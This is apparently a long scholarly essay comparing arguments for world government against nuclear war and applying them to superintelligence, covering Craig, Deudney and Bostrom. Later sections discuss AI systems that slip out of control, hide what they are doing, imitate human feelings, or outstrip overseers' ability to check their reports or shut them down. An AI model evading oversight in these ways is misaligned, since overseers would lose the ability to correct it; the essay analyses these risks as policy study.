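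This requires much less than Morgenthau's remedy, and it doesn't need Niebuhr's world community to exist first. But attitudes can fade, an objection Craig makes to more recent scholars who hope that people will come to see nuclear weapons as barbaric and ridiculous, as they came to see slavery. He points out that nothing would stop people who have changed their minds once from changing them back.

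In *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), Herz conceded that the territorial state was not dying as he had predicted, though the journal's editors remarked that some readers might think he had been right the first time. He had shown that states could no longer guarantee their people's safety, but not that people would therefore stop obeying them, and decolonisation was creating dozens of new states that their citizens wanted.

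### The answer that prevailed

After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers settled for deterrence. Each kept enough weapons to destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Craig thinks they accepted this because it reduced the danger without requiring either to submit to an authority it didn't control.

Kenneth Waltz turned the practice of nuclear deterrence into a theory. He argued that leaders fighting with conventional weapons often wrongly believe they can win with bearable losses. They can't make this mistake with nuclear weapons, because even a small chance of retaliation puts their cities at risk. Waltz therefore believed that the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries could make war less likely, and that efforts to prevent it were futile and counterproductive. Nøhr quotes his warning that the prospect of a world government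 "would be an invitation to prepare for world civil war", because states that expected a central authority to rule them would have strong reason to fight over who controlled it.

Waltz set conditions for deterrence to work: some of a country's weapons must survive an attack, the country must not need to launch them quickly in response to a warning that could be false, and it must be impossible to fire them by accident or without authority. Advocates of a world state doubt that every nuclear power will always meet these conditions. Craig wrote in 2003 that expecting deterrence never to fail is a "utopian and ahistorical kind of thinking". Realists usually make this complaint about other views, and Craig made it about realists who rely on deterrence.

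Waltz's defenders can point out that no great powers have fought a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949. This record is evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it hardly helps distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, and the case for a world state depends on which of those is closer. If the risk had been 1 per cent in every year since 1949, the world would still have had about a 46 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war until now. At 3 per cent, the chance would have been about 10 per cent.

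Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, cites a more direct study of how deterrence fails. In a series of war games about a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, three of fifteen rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. This suggests that a war between nuclear powers could easily escalate out of control. It is not an estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war, because each game started with a war already under way and the players weren't under the pressure that real leaders would face.

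Craig also considers whether a country could escape the problem through better weapons. In 2008 he thought missile defences were too easy to defeat with decoys, and that no American president could be sure a first strike would destroy every enemy missile, when even a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

### Why Craig wants a monopoly of weapons

Craig's 2008 essay revived the argument when many scholars preferred something looser than a world state. Advocates of "global governance", such as Anthony McGrew and David Held, wanted to strengthen international institutions step by step, and Held insisted that the world's people should control them democratically. They often cited the European Union, whose members gave up some sovereignty without being conquered. Craig agrees that this path is easier. But the Union could not stop the war in Bosnia or keep Britain out of the Iraq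 war, because its members kept control of their own armies. An institution with that weakness could not stop a nuclear power either.

In his 2019 article, Craig develops this into an argument about assurance. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a few are enough to win a confrontation with a disarmed opponent. A country that gives up its arsenal therefore needs to know that every rival has done the same and cannot rearm in secret. Promises and inspections leave some doubt, which no government will accept. Craig concludes that only a world state could reassure everyone. It would have to take all nuclear weapons from existing states and stop anyone from building more.

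Craig borrows the idea from Wendt but drops some of Wendt's requirements, such as the ability to act as a single agent. He requires only that the world state have a monopoly on war-making weapons and that everyone accept this monopoly. His article argues against Deudney, who wants binding mutual restraint without a world state. Craig objects that China and Russia would reject such an order as disguised American rule.

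Craig's main evidence is the failed plan of 1946. When the American government discussed international control, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating would not be enough. In February 1946, a radio report revealed Soviet atomic spying, which made the danger of cheating vivid. Stalin feared that the Americans would control the agency. Craig infers that neither country would have disarmed for good under anything weaker than an authoritative world government.

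The evidence supports only part of that inference. Both governments refused an arrangement that left them some doubt, but this does not show that they would have accepted a stronger authority, and Craig himself thinks they would not have. He writes that the United States would have agreed only if it controlled the system, and that Stalin would not have agreed "in a million years" even to the milder Acheson-Lilienthal plan. A stronger authority would have frightened Stalin more, since he objected to who would run it. The events of 1946 are at least as much evidence that a world state is unattainable because governments will not accept one.

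A world state may also be unable to provide the certainty that Craig demands of its alternatives. National governments have a monopoly of legitimate force, yet none knows where every illegal gun is. Unlike ordinary inspectors, a world state could keep some weapons itself, so somebody with ten hidden warheads could threaten it but not overpower it. This would make cheating less rewarding, even if it were still possible. But every country would have to trust whoever commanded those weapons. Craig acknowledges the danger of tyranny and says that the task is to prevent it, but he does not explain how.

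Nøhr accepts that deterrence will eventually fail, but he argues that a world state will too. He draws on Rousseau, who asked what state could hope to last forever if Sparta and Rome had perished, and expects ambitious people to wear down any constitution in the end. Rival powers would then reappear, and they would still know how to make the bomb. This is a fair reply to Craig's claim that only a world state can solve the problem for good, though a weaker one to anyone who would be content with a few safer centuries.

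### Getting there, or arriving anyway

Craig acknowledges that his world state is not close. He writes that it can come about only through compromise among the large nuclear powers, and that illiberal governments must be able to tolerate it. The compromise also has to come before a nuclear war, because the survivors would understand the need for a world government too late. He suggests no terms that might persuade the United States, Russia and China to agree, although by his own account each would have to risk everything on the result.

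In 2008 he used history to answer the objection that a world state is impractical. Hostile groups with different cultures had repeatedly merged into larger states, he argued, and anyone who predicted a European union seventy years earlier would have sounded insane. But conquest produced most of those mergers, and nuclear weapons have made conquering a great power close to suicidal. European countries did unite peacefully, though most did so under American military protection.

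Craig's timing also looks worse than it did. In 2019 he still described the "unipolar moment", the period of American dominance after the Cold War, as an opportunity to build a new order. He had warned in 2008 that interest in world government might fade if a power such as China rose quickly and started a new Cold War. Lewis-Jones now says the United States faces two near-peer adversaries. American dominance may never have been much of an opportunity, since China and Russia had good reason to expect any world state founded at that time to be American. Korab-Karpowicz (2018), in *Why a World State Is Unnecessary*, denies that a world state is needed at all.

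Craig argues that states ought to build a world state because they fear nuclear war, while Wendt argues that they will end up in one whether or not they want it. Wendt's theory is driven by a struggle for recognition, meaning acceptance by others as an equal with rights. Wendt expects this struggle to take the world from a system of states to a society with shared rules, then to a world society that protects people as well as states, then to collective security, and finally to a world state. As Craig explains the theory, weaker societies will come to see that they must choose between domination by powerful states and membership of a world state, because they could not trust a looser system to protect them.

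This theory doesn't depend on nuclear weapons. Any technology that makes war more destructive would push in the same direction, and small nations could want recognition even if no weapon threatened the species. But Wendt sets no date for a world state, and at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, each century of waiting carries a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war. According to Craig, Wendt expects future wars to speed up the process by teaching people the harm anarchy does, which requires that enough people survive those wars. In a 2005 reply that Lewis-Jones cites, Shannon complained that talk of inevitability distracts from what people would have to do to make a world state possible. Those who believe Wendt might well decide to wait, although his argument gives no assurance that waiting is safe.

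### Why nuclear states will not disarm

Lewis-Jones asks why states hold on to nuclear weapons so firmly if the weapons endanger them. He distinguishes national security, which protects a state against its enemies, from existential security, which protects humanity against extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. He thinks existential security probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons, and he criticises Craig and Deudney for not explaining why governments that recognise the danger haven't acted on it.

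His explanation is that states want physical safety and also a stable sense of who they are, which scholars call ontological security. Jennifer Mitzen argues that even a dangerous rivalry can provide this sense, because the rivalry becomes a routine and each side defines itself against the other. A nuclear power that disarmed would lose part of its identity. Lewis-Jones points to NATO, which declares it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. But liberal democracies say they respect human rights while threatening to kill millions of civilians, and he hopes this contradiction will eventually trouble them enough to disarm. He wants them to replace deterrence with common security, under which rivals would seek safety together rather than against each other.

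The theory helps to explain why nuclear policy changes so little even when circumstances change. But Lewis-Jones also claims that nuclear states cannot be pursuing survival, because deterrence puts their survival at risk. This doesn't follow, since a government may think that keeping its weapons is dangerous but that giving them up while others keep theirs is more dangerous. The NATO declaration fits that explanation at least as well, because it makes the alliance's possession of nuclear weapons depend on whether others have them.

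If Craig is right, persuading governments that nuclear weapons conflict with their values will achieve little until somebody can guarantee that their rivals have disarmed. Lewis-Jones's view implies that even a perfect guarantee might not be enough, because governments would still be attached to their weapons. Both could be right, which would make a world state harder to reach than either suggests.

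### Which premises depend on the bomb

Herz's claim that borders no longer protect people applies to any danger that can cross them. That would include an engineered pandemic, or an AI system that humans could not control, since such a system could act through computer networks anywhere. Craig demands that states agree before the disaster because the disaster would be irreversible, so the same demand would apply to a threat that took years to destroy civilisation if nobody could stop it once it had begun.

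The case for a standing force depends on speed. A missile can cross from Russia to the United States in about half an hour, which leaves no time to assemble a coalition, so any force meant to prevent an attack has to be ready beforehand. If AI systems slipped out of control gradually and visibly, ordinary governments might have time to act together without a permanent authority above them. If AI improved very quickly, or hid what it was doing, the situation would be closer to the nuclear one.

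Craig's assurance argument assumes that a small hidden violation can be decisive. This is true of warheads but uncertain for AI. As long as dangerous systems need enormous data centres, violations would be hard to hide, and an international body might give adequate assurance without ruling the world. If someone could build such a system with ordinary equipment, both inspectors and a world state would face a harder problem than finding a hidden warhead.

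The deterrence reply depends much more heavily on facts about nuclear weapons. It works because leaders know what retaliation would do to them and because they control their own weapons. Loss of control over AI would violate Waltz's condition that nobody fires a weapon by accident or without authority. The reply that defeated the case for a world state during the Cold War is therefore much less convincing when the danger is loss of control over AI.

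Craig's remedy assumes that states own the weapons. His world state would collect them from a handful of governments that answer to no higher authority. AI companies do answer to governments, so much of the work could begin within individual countries. Lewis-Jones's obstacle may also be weaker for AI. Nuclear powers have had decades to build their identities around their arsenals, but no government has yet had a superintelligence to become attached to.

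The case for a world state also depends on how long the danger lasts. Nobody can disinvent the bomb, so Craig wants an authority that never lapses, which makes Nøhr's objection that every state eventually falls a serious one. The danger from AI might be concentrated in the years before people learn to build superintelligence safely, in which case an authority that lasted through those years could be enough. But if the safe methods cost more than the unsafe ones, somebody would always be tempted to use the unsafe ones, and enforcement would be needed permanently, as it is with nuclear weapons.

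Morgenthau and Niebuhr saw people's lack of loyalty to a world community as the main obstacle to world government. People without that loyalty have no more reason to obey a world government when the danger is AI than when it is nuclear weapons. Niebuhr did allow that a common enemy can unite people. The bomb could never be that enemy, because people feared it in one another's hands, but an AI system with its own aims could be. Governments would have to see it that way, though, and a government that fears its rival's AI more than its own will keep treating the rival as the enemy.

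## Deudney's alternative to a world state and its application to superintelligence

Craig wants a world state strong enough to disarm the United States and Russia, but he leaves open how to stop it from becoming a tyranny. Daniel Deudney, a political theorist at Johns Hopkins University, starts from that problem. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people are secure only if they avoid both extremes, anarchy and hierarchy. Foreign armies may kill them under anarchy, and their own government may kill them under an unchecked hierarchy, which Craig calls "death by state" in his account of the theory. A world state would remove the danger from foreign armies, but if it turned murderous, its subjects would have no other country to flee to.

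Deudney's remedy is a political order in which the members restrain one another and nobody holds unchecked power. He calls it republican, in the old sense of the word, and traces the idea from classical antiquity to the founding of the United States. The American constitution is a rough example. The president commands the army but needs Congress to pay for it, and the member states kept their own militias. The area that needs such an order grows with technology. A ballistic missile can reach any place on Earth in under an hour, so Deudney thinks the whole planet now needs the kind of rules that towns have always had, such as a ban on keeping howitzers at home.

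Deudney also thinks that a world government would not have to resemble a state. States have armies, secret services and leaders who can act quickly largely because they face other states. A world government would have no foreigners to fight, so, as Craig reports the argument, its founders could set it up without the means to oppress anyone. This argument covers only foreign enemies. A member that secretly built ten warheads would be as dangerous as any foreign power, and civil wars have often made governments more centralised. A world government without an army therefore needs some other way to stop members from building such weapons, or to make sure that they gain little by doing so.

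Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have also made states more despotic. A leader with minutes to respond to a missile warning can't consult a parliament, and arsenals require secrecy. Fear that weapons will leak to terrorists also leads governments to adopt policing that erodes individual rights, which he calls "liberty fallout". If he is right, anarchy between states produces hierarchy inside them, and even people who value liberty over survival have a reason to want nuclear disarmament.

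### Versions of nuclear one-worldism

Nuclear one-worldists disagree about who should hold the weapons in the new political order they want. Deudney calls James Burnham's version "imperial". Burnham, an American analyst whom Deudney considers a chronic extremist, wanted the United States to use its early nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union quickly and then form a world government. The Chicago Committee to Draft a World Constitution proposed a "maximal" version, a full liberal democratic state with a federal constitution. "Minimal" world federalists wanted a state whose only power was a monopoly of nuclear weapons. In Morgenthau's "tragic" version, a world state is necessary but unattainable.

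These writers all knew that a world government might become a despotism. They proposed many checks and balances, but according to Deudney none seemed strong enough to rely on, and the debate stalled. To avoid this problem, he would have governments take successively deeper steps of arms control until they had a union with almost nothing in it to control, rather than build a world state first and then work out how to control it. The union would forbid everyone, itself included, to possess deployed nuclear weapons, and ideally no international body would have more than a residual capacity for violence. He calls this version "republican-federal".

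The union would be a world government in the broad sense, since its rules would cover every country, but it would not be a world state. The proposal has also become looser over time. Craig quotes *Bounding Power* as proposing a "fully nonhierarchical, fully republican, world federal government", whereas the 2024 chapter describes a confederation whose members have an explicit right to leave. That right makes joining much less frightening, but it also means the union can't guarantee that a nuclear power's rivals have disarmed for good, which Craig thinks every nuclear power will demand.

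### What deep arms control would consist of

Ordinary arms control leaves deterrence in place and tries to make it safer. Deudney puts arms control and complete disarmament on the same scale, from "shallow" to "deep" measures, because both lengthen the time between a decision to use nuclear weapons and the ability to do so. He observes that the main treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles and aircraft, which give leaders so little time, and hardly limited warheads. He therefore wants more attention paid to a neglected proposal to abolish ballistic missiles.

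Deudney's scheme centres on controlling uranium and plutonium. Governments would fully inventory their weapons-usable material, which he estimates would roughly fill a high-school gymnasium. They would stop producing plutonium, cut back uranium enrichment and dismantle all deployed weapons. A global military force could guard the remaining material, or governments could dispose of it by burning it in reactors or burying it, but Deudney expects the nuclear powers to resist both options. He prefers what he calls a recessed deterrent, in which each member would keep the means to rebuild nuclear weapons at isolated, hardened sites with strong defences against aircraft and missiles. The sites would be alike in every country, and members would monitor one another's.

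Deudney's answer to the problem of hidden warheads is that a cheat could threaten the others only until they rebuilt their own weapons. The defences are meant to stop the cheat from destroying the sites first. The arrangement is weaker in a crisis, when every government would worry that its rival had already started to rebuild. Even so, a race to rearm over several months is much less dangerous than a decision a president has to make within minutes.

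Another group of measures would slow the invention of weapons. Both superpowers paid large organisations to invent things, so every arms control agreement faced what Deudney calls "chronic, almost planned, obsolescence". Bans on testing help because they hinder development as well as deployment, but he wants to intervene earlier. He revives a proposal by the physicist Niels Bohr that laboratories everywhere should be open to one another. He cites as a model the Antarctic Treaty, which combines disarmament and open science with visits at short notice.

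He would then use the extra time to change who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. More than one official would have to agree to any use. States would make parallel changes to their own constitutions, so that each was bound by its own law and no world enforcer was needed. Leaders would lose part of their immunity and could face criminal charges in courts open to everyone. Schooling, oaths and ceremonies would remind people what the weapons do. Deudney even suggests occasionally exploding a nuclear weapon in some remote place while the responsible officials sit as close as is minimally safe. Hardly anyone now in charge of nuclear weapons has ever seen one go off, so the suggestion addresses a real difficulty, even if it sounds eccentric.

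The scheme depends on governments continuing to cooperate after the initial alarm has passed. Courts can convict a leader only if somebody arrests him, and Deudney proposes uniform standards of policing but no police force strong enough to subdue a great power. He would probably answer that he wants to avoid creating a force of that size. That answer is consistent, but it leaves the other members to deal with the worst violations, as they do now.

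### The objection that the order would be American

Craig mainly objects that Deudney's republican order would amount to a *Pax Americana*, a peace on American terms, which illiberal nuclear powers would reject. His main evidence is the failure in 1946 to create an atomic authority, which the Soviet Union expected the West to run. He adds that no powerful supranational body for arms control has emerged since. He thinks nuclear states avoid using their weapons because they fear retaliation, and that institutions constrain them no more than they did sixty years ago.

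The end of the Cold War is the best evidence on the other side. Mikhail Gorbachev led an illiberal state with the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and greatly strengthen the United Nations. Deudney says there is strong evidence that one-worldist ideas guided his diplomacy with Ronald Reagan. Soviet physicists such as Evgeny Velikhov, Gorbachev's science adviser, had exchanged ideas about arms control with Western colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which were international meetings of scientists. Party theorists revised Marxism to fit one-worldist ideas, saying the party should advance the interests of the human species rather than those of the working class. Reagan had belonged to the Los Angeles peace movement in the late 1940s, long before he was known as a hard-line anti-communist.

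Gorbachev's treaties suggest that an illiberal power does not have to see deep disarmament as submission to America. But Gorbachev was a reformer who was already loosening the Soviet system, and his treaties created no authority above the two states and left both with large arsenals. The Soviet Union then collapsed, and a later autocrat could easily conclude that Gorbachev's policy, which he called New Thinking, helped cause the collapse.

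The treaties have not lasted well either. Deudney writes that the United States withdrew from several landmark agreements while its offensive nuclear forces became more capable, and that relations with Russia are as bad as in the worst days of the Cold War. He argues that arms control worked while governments maintained it, and blames them for failing to persist. This is fair as history, but it lends some support to Craig's complaint that nothing in such an order makes governments maintain arms control.

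Deudney has a better reply in the design of the union. The United States would lose its deployed nuclear weapons along with everybody else, and there would be no central force for it to capture. According to Deudney, the advocates of repair among American opponents of arms control see it as a step towards oppressive world government, so they are unlikely to be hoping to rule the world through it. He also thinks countries without nuclear weapons could begin by themselves, with shared education, oaths and ceremonies, and then press the nuclear powers to join. An order that began this way would look much less American than the Baruch Plan did.

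Russia and China could still object that a world without nuclear weapons favours whoever has the strongest conventional forces. The openness Deudney's proposal requires is also harder on an autocracy than on a democracy. Open laboratories, foreign visits at short notice and courts that can try a head of state would all weaken a regime that depends on secrecy, even if no American were involved. Craig's objection is therefore stronger if it is about liberalism rather than American power. His own world state would face the same problem, because it would also have to inspect closed countries.

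### Carrying the theory over to AI

Deudney has applied his theory to superintelligence. In 2024 he published the essay *Bounding Superpowers* with Devanshu Singh, who worked as an AI researcher before turning to political science. Its subtitle mentions the control problem, public safety and republican constitutionalism. The essay appeared in *Isonomia Quarterly*, a journal for general readers that features world government prominently. In *Why Isonomia Quarterly?*, the journal's editor, Christensen (2024), describes the essay as about artificial superintelligence and how constitutional republicanism can help solve the problem. The "superpowers" of the title are probably capabilities more than countries, since Deudney's nuclear chapter, also from 2024, proposes a political order that would regulate only "superpower capabilities".

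Deudney therefore directly links the nuclear and AI debates. The nuclear chapter is also detailed enough to show which of his remedies would still work if the dangerous technology were a superintelligence.

Deudney's diagnosis applies easily to superintelligence, because a race to build it could produce both of the extremes he warns against, one after the other. If several developers compete under anarchy, one of them may build something that nobody can control. If one of them wins and keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Deudney describes a similar situation in the Cold War, when each superpower feared that the other might come to control the oceans, the air and orbital space, and was tempted to control them itself.

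The remedies depend on who would hold the power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* recommends drawing them from the tradition of constitutional design that runs from Polybius to Madison, and it distinguishes several meanings of "AI dictatorship". A company might become too powerful to regulate, a government might use AI to watch and control its population, or the AI itself might rule. In the first two cases, the would-be dictators are human, so the old methods might work. A rule that several officials must approve any large training run would work much like Deudney's rule for nuclear use. Criminal liability might be easier to apply to the head of a company than in the nuclear case, because the head of a company has no sovereign immunity.

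The recessed deterrent is harder to adapt to superintelligence. Its closest equivalent would be a world in which countries keep their data centres and researchers but nobody has a superintelligence. Countries would then have only as much warning as it takes to train one, and better training methods shorten that time. Suppose that training a dangerous system on the permitted hardware would take a year, and that each year improved methods halve the computation needed. After two years, the same hardware could train it in three months. A government that had agreed to the arrangement because a year's warning seemed enough would have to keep renegotiating it or destroy some of its chips.

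The fallback of rearming is also weaker for superintelligence. A state that rebuilds its bombs after a rival has cheated can deter the rival again, because a few bombs are enough to threaten a great many people. Nobody knows whether the second country to build a superintelligence could deter the first in the same way. If the first superintelligence had escaped control, building another would hardly help. The risk of losing control would also make a right to leave the union much more dangerous. Other members can watch a departing state assemble warheads and respond over months, but a departing state that lost control of an AI might harm everyone, including itself.

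Open laboratories may be riskier for AI than for nuclear weapons. Someone who learns how a warhead works still needs plutonium, but publishing how to train a dangerous AI might give readers much of what they need to build one. Inspectors could see the research without releasing it to the public, although this would give up part of Bohr's idea that openness between countries would create trust. Developers find out what an AI system can do by training and running it, so a strict ban on testing would slow them down, but it would also stop safety researchers from learning how such systems fail.

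Governments would also give up more by renouncing superintelligence than by renouncing nuclear weapons. Deudney can describe the nuclear arsenals as a machine for demolishing civilisation that serves no civilian purpose and that humanity would be better off without. Few people would say that of an AI that might cure diseases. A government asked to forgo such large benefits would have more reason to suspect that its rivals were still pursuing them in secret.

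### Overseers who are less able than the thing they oversee

Deudney's scheme is hardest to apply when the AI itself has to be restrained. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that nuclear weapons need human operators. Much of Deudney's scheme restrains those operators. Oaths, the threat of prison and a frightening explosion in the desert all depend on the operators having ordinary human feelings. An AI might have nothing like those feelings, or might imitate them convincingly.

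Republican restraint also assumes that the parties are roughly evenly matched. James Madison wrote in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Congress can restrain a president because its members understand what he is doing, can act against him, and want power as much as he does. Even if he is cleverer than they are, the gap is too small for him to outmanoeuvre all of them for years unnoticed.

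Overseers need not be as able as the people they oversee. Hospital boards oversee surgeons, and ministers who know little about engineering are responsible for nuclear power stations. This oversight works because the overseers can ask other surgeons and engineers, bad results eventually show, and the experts want to keep their jobs. Each of these supports would be doubtful with a superintelligence. The only available second opinion might come from another AI. Bad results might show only when it was too late to act on them. And a threat to shut the system down works only while people can carry it out.

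Perhaps several superintelligences could restrain one another. A commenter on *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines different AIs policing one another's attempts to manipulate people, and doubts that events are clearly heading towards a single dominant system. Such a world would restore the rough equality that Madison needed, but only among the AIs, not between them and humans. Humans would be like a small country among great powers, and a balance of power has not always protected such countries. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept their balance partly by dividing Poland among themselves.

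*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, using a simple economic model of an AI that wants to acquire things and could take them from humans by force. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how much each AI takes. An AI with a monopoly still has reason to restrain itself, because people who keep most of what they produce will go on producing, and the AI can take a share for longer. According to the paper, the monopolist in this model becomes "a rational autocrat rather than a ravager" under surprisingly weak conditions.

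The AI spares people because their work is useful to it, much as a farmer spares a cow that gives milk. This requires human output to stay worth more to the AI than whatever else it could do with the same land, energy and materials. Human autocrats meet this condition because they can't replace their subjects, but a superintelligence that could do all the work itself might not. Being able to flee to a rival might not protect people either, since the rivals might do better by agreeing not to compete for them. Even if the model is right about the outcome, Deudney could not accept it as security, because everyone would be living under an autocrat, the kind of hierarchy he built his theory to avoid.

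The same difficulty would arise if people gave a superintelligence limited authority on purpose, for instance to detect forbidden AI projects. Its makers could build in some safeguards by confining it to that one task, leaving every other decision to national or local governments, and keeping trained people ready to take over if it failed. These measures would be expensive, and the trained people would lose their skills without practice, but it is fairly clear how to arrange them.

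Other safeguards depend on people's ability to judge what the system does. Republican government requires officials to give reasons that citizens can examine and reject. Suppose the system reports that a data centre is about to produce a dangerous AI, but the evidence is an analysis that no human can follow. Governments would have to either obey without understanding why or ignore a warning that may be right. A simpler explanation written by the same system would help only if people could check that it matches the analysis. A court or a second chamber would not solve this problem, because its members could not follow the evidence either.

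The power to correct the system has the same problem. A constitution could give a council the right to switch the system off, which would be useful against an obvious fault. But the council would have to notice a subtle fault before it could act, probably using information the system had supplied. A well-designed system might report its own errors honestly, and the council would then work well, but the arrangement's safety would come mostly from the AI's training and only slightly from the constitution.

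How much this matters depends on the size of the gap in ability. Today's institutions restrain people and organisations far more capable than the average voter, and AI tools might help overseers keep up with somewhat more capable systems. Republican restraint could plausibly work on such systems. It becomes doubtful when overseers can no longer tell good help from bad help from their AI tools, and nobody has shown where that point lies.

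Deudney's rule about possession therefore applies to superintelligence better than the rest of his theory. His nuclear union forbids anyone to have a deployed bomb, rather than giving the bomb to a trustworthy world body and then trying to keep that body honest. The same principle would count against a superintelligence held by the United Nations as well as one held by a company, at least until people knew how to control it. The restraints would then fall on governments and developers, who are human and can watch one another. Their agreement would have to be in force before anyone built the system, because afterwards the system might be more powerful than they are.

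## Bostrom's singleton and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, came to the subject of global authority by asking which kinds of world order could survive everything people might eventually invent, whereas the realists and Deudney had begun with war between states.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. Bostrom took the term from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member.

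A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. Bostrom also includes a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose that people who follow the code treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can detect cheats, outsiders gain by joining, and eventually everyone does. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate everyone's actions, Bostrom counts the result as a single agency, although it has no government.

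Bostrom also thinks a singleton could form if all advanced cultures accepted the same values. That would work only if the values were impartial. Francis I of France supposedly said that he and the Emperor Charles V agreed completely because both wanted Milan, but that shared desire put them in conflict.

### What only a singleton can do

According to Bostrom, every singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He thinks a world with many independent powers may be unable to solve some of these problems. One is an arms race in weapons that could cause extinction. Another is the race to colonise space in the economist Robin Hanson's model, which wastes most of the resources there. Competition could also push human evolution towards a future that nobody would choose.

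Bostrom also lists the danger that one state or group might gain a decisive technological lead, perhaps through superintelligence, and use it to harm or rob everyone else. The winner might then form a singleton itself. He argues that a singleton founded beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for AI risk, adds that an AI singleton might obliterate civilisation on coming to power. Although a singleton could solve humanity's coordination problems, it may not want to.

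The claim is also partly true by definition. If a set of norms that reliably enforces itself counts as a singleton, then so would almost any arrangement that solved all these problems. Deudney's union is a hard case because it has no central agency able to defend its own supremacy and its members may leave. But if its rules held everywhere and permanently, Bostrom could call it a singleton of the moral-code kind. Someone can therefore accept that humanity needs a singleton without accepting that it needs a world state.

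Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Like Wendt, he cites the long trend from small bands to nation states and international bodies. He adds that better surveillance and AI could help a singleton form, while cryptography could make a centralised one harder to establish. But he doesn't claim a singleton would be good. When an ordinary state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can invade or set a better example, and its rivals may overtake it. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough security technology it might last forever.

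### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than wise policy.

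In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass instead of plutonium or enriched uranium. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and a ban on nuclear physics would have made people wonder what the government was hiding. Once the secret was out, governments would have had to confiscate the world's glass and raid private homes to find what was left. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario because in the alternative, law and order collapse altogether.

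The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly disapprove of what they do.
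2. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are involved.
3. People and states have a wide range of recognisably human motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few "the apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than twice the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but well short of extinction.

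The hypothesis requires only one black ball somewhere in the urn, which makes it fairly easy to believe. Small chances add up over many inventions, as they do over many years. If each invention has an independent chance of one in 10,000 of being a black ball, there is about an 86 per cent chance that 20,000 inventions include at least one. Nobody knows the real chance. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The calculation also doesn't show when a black ball would be drawn, and one that nobody will draw for a thousand years is a poor reason to reorganise the world now.

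### Four ways to draw a black ball

Bostrom sorts black balls by how the disaster comes about.

| Type | Why disaster follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
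| 2b | Very many actors each gain from doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that careful people miss | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

The first type depends on how many people would use the technology. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if doing so were easy and punishment could not deter them. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. He estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk of this type by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people or everybody, so the number of attackers needed for a disaster could be anything from one to several thousand. If that number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step between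 one and 10,000, halving the number of attackers averts the disaster in about 7.5 per cent of cases (log 2 ÷ log 10,000).

The first-strike example challenges the view that deterrence solved the nuclear problem for good. The superpowers' ability to retaliate depended largely on missile submarines, which were very hard to find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroyed other warheads over a much larger area, and missile launches were very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have expected to survive, and mutual fear could easily have started a war. The example shows that states' ability to meet Waltz's conditions for deterrence depends partly on physics and engineering, which no government controls.

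Bostrom illustrates dangers that careful people miss with Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists had calculated that it would not. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

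### Policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects stopping all invention because that would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives might help where the danger comes from only a few governments, since two nuclear rivals that got along as well as Finland and Sweden would have little to fear from each other. It would not work against a danger that a single fanatic could unleash. This leaves much better policing within states and much stronger governance between them.

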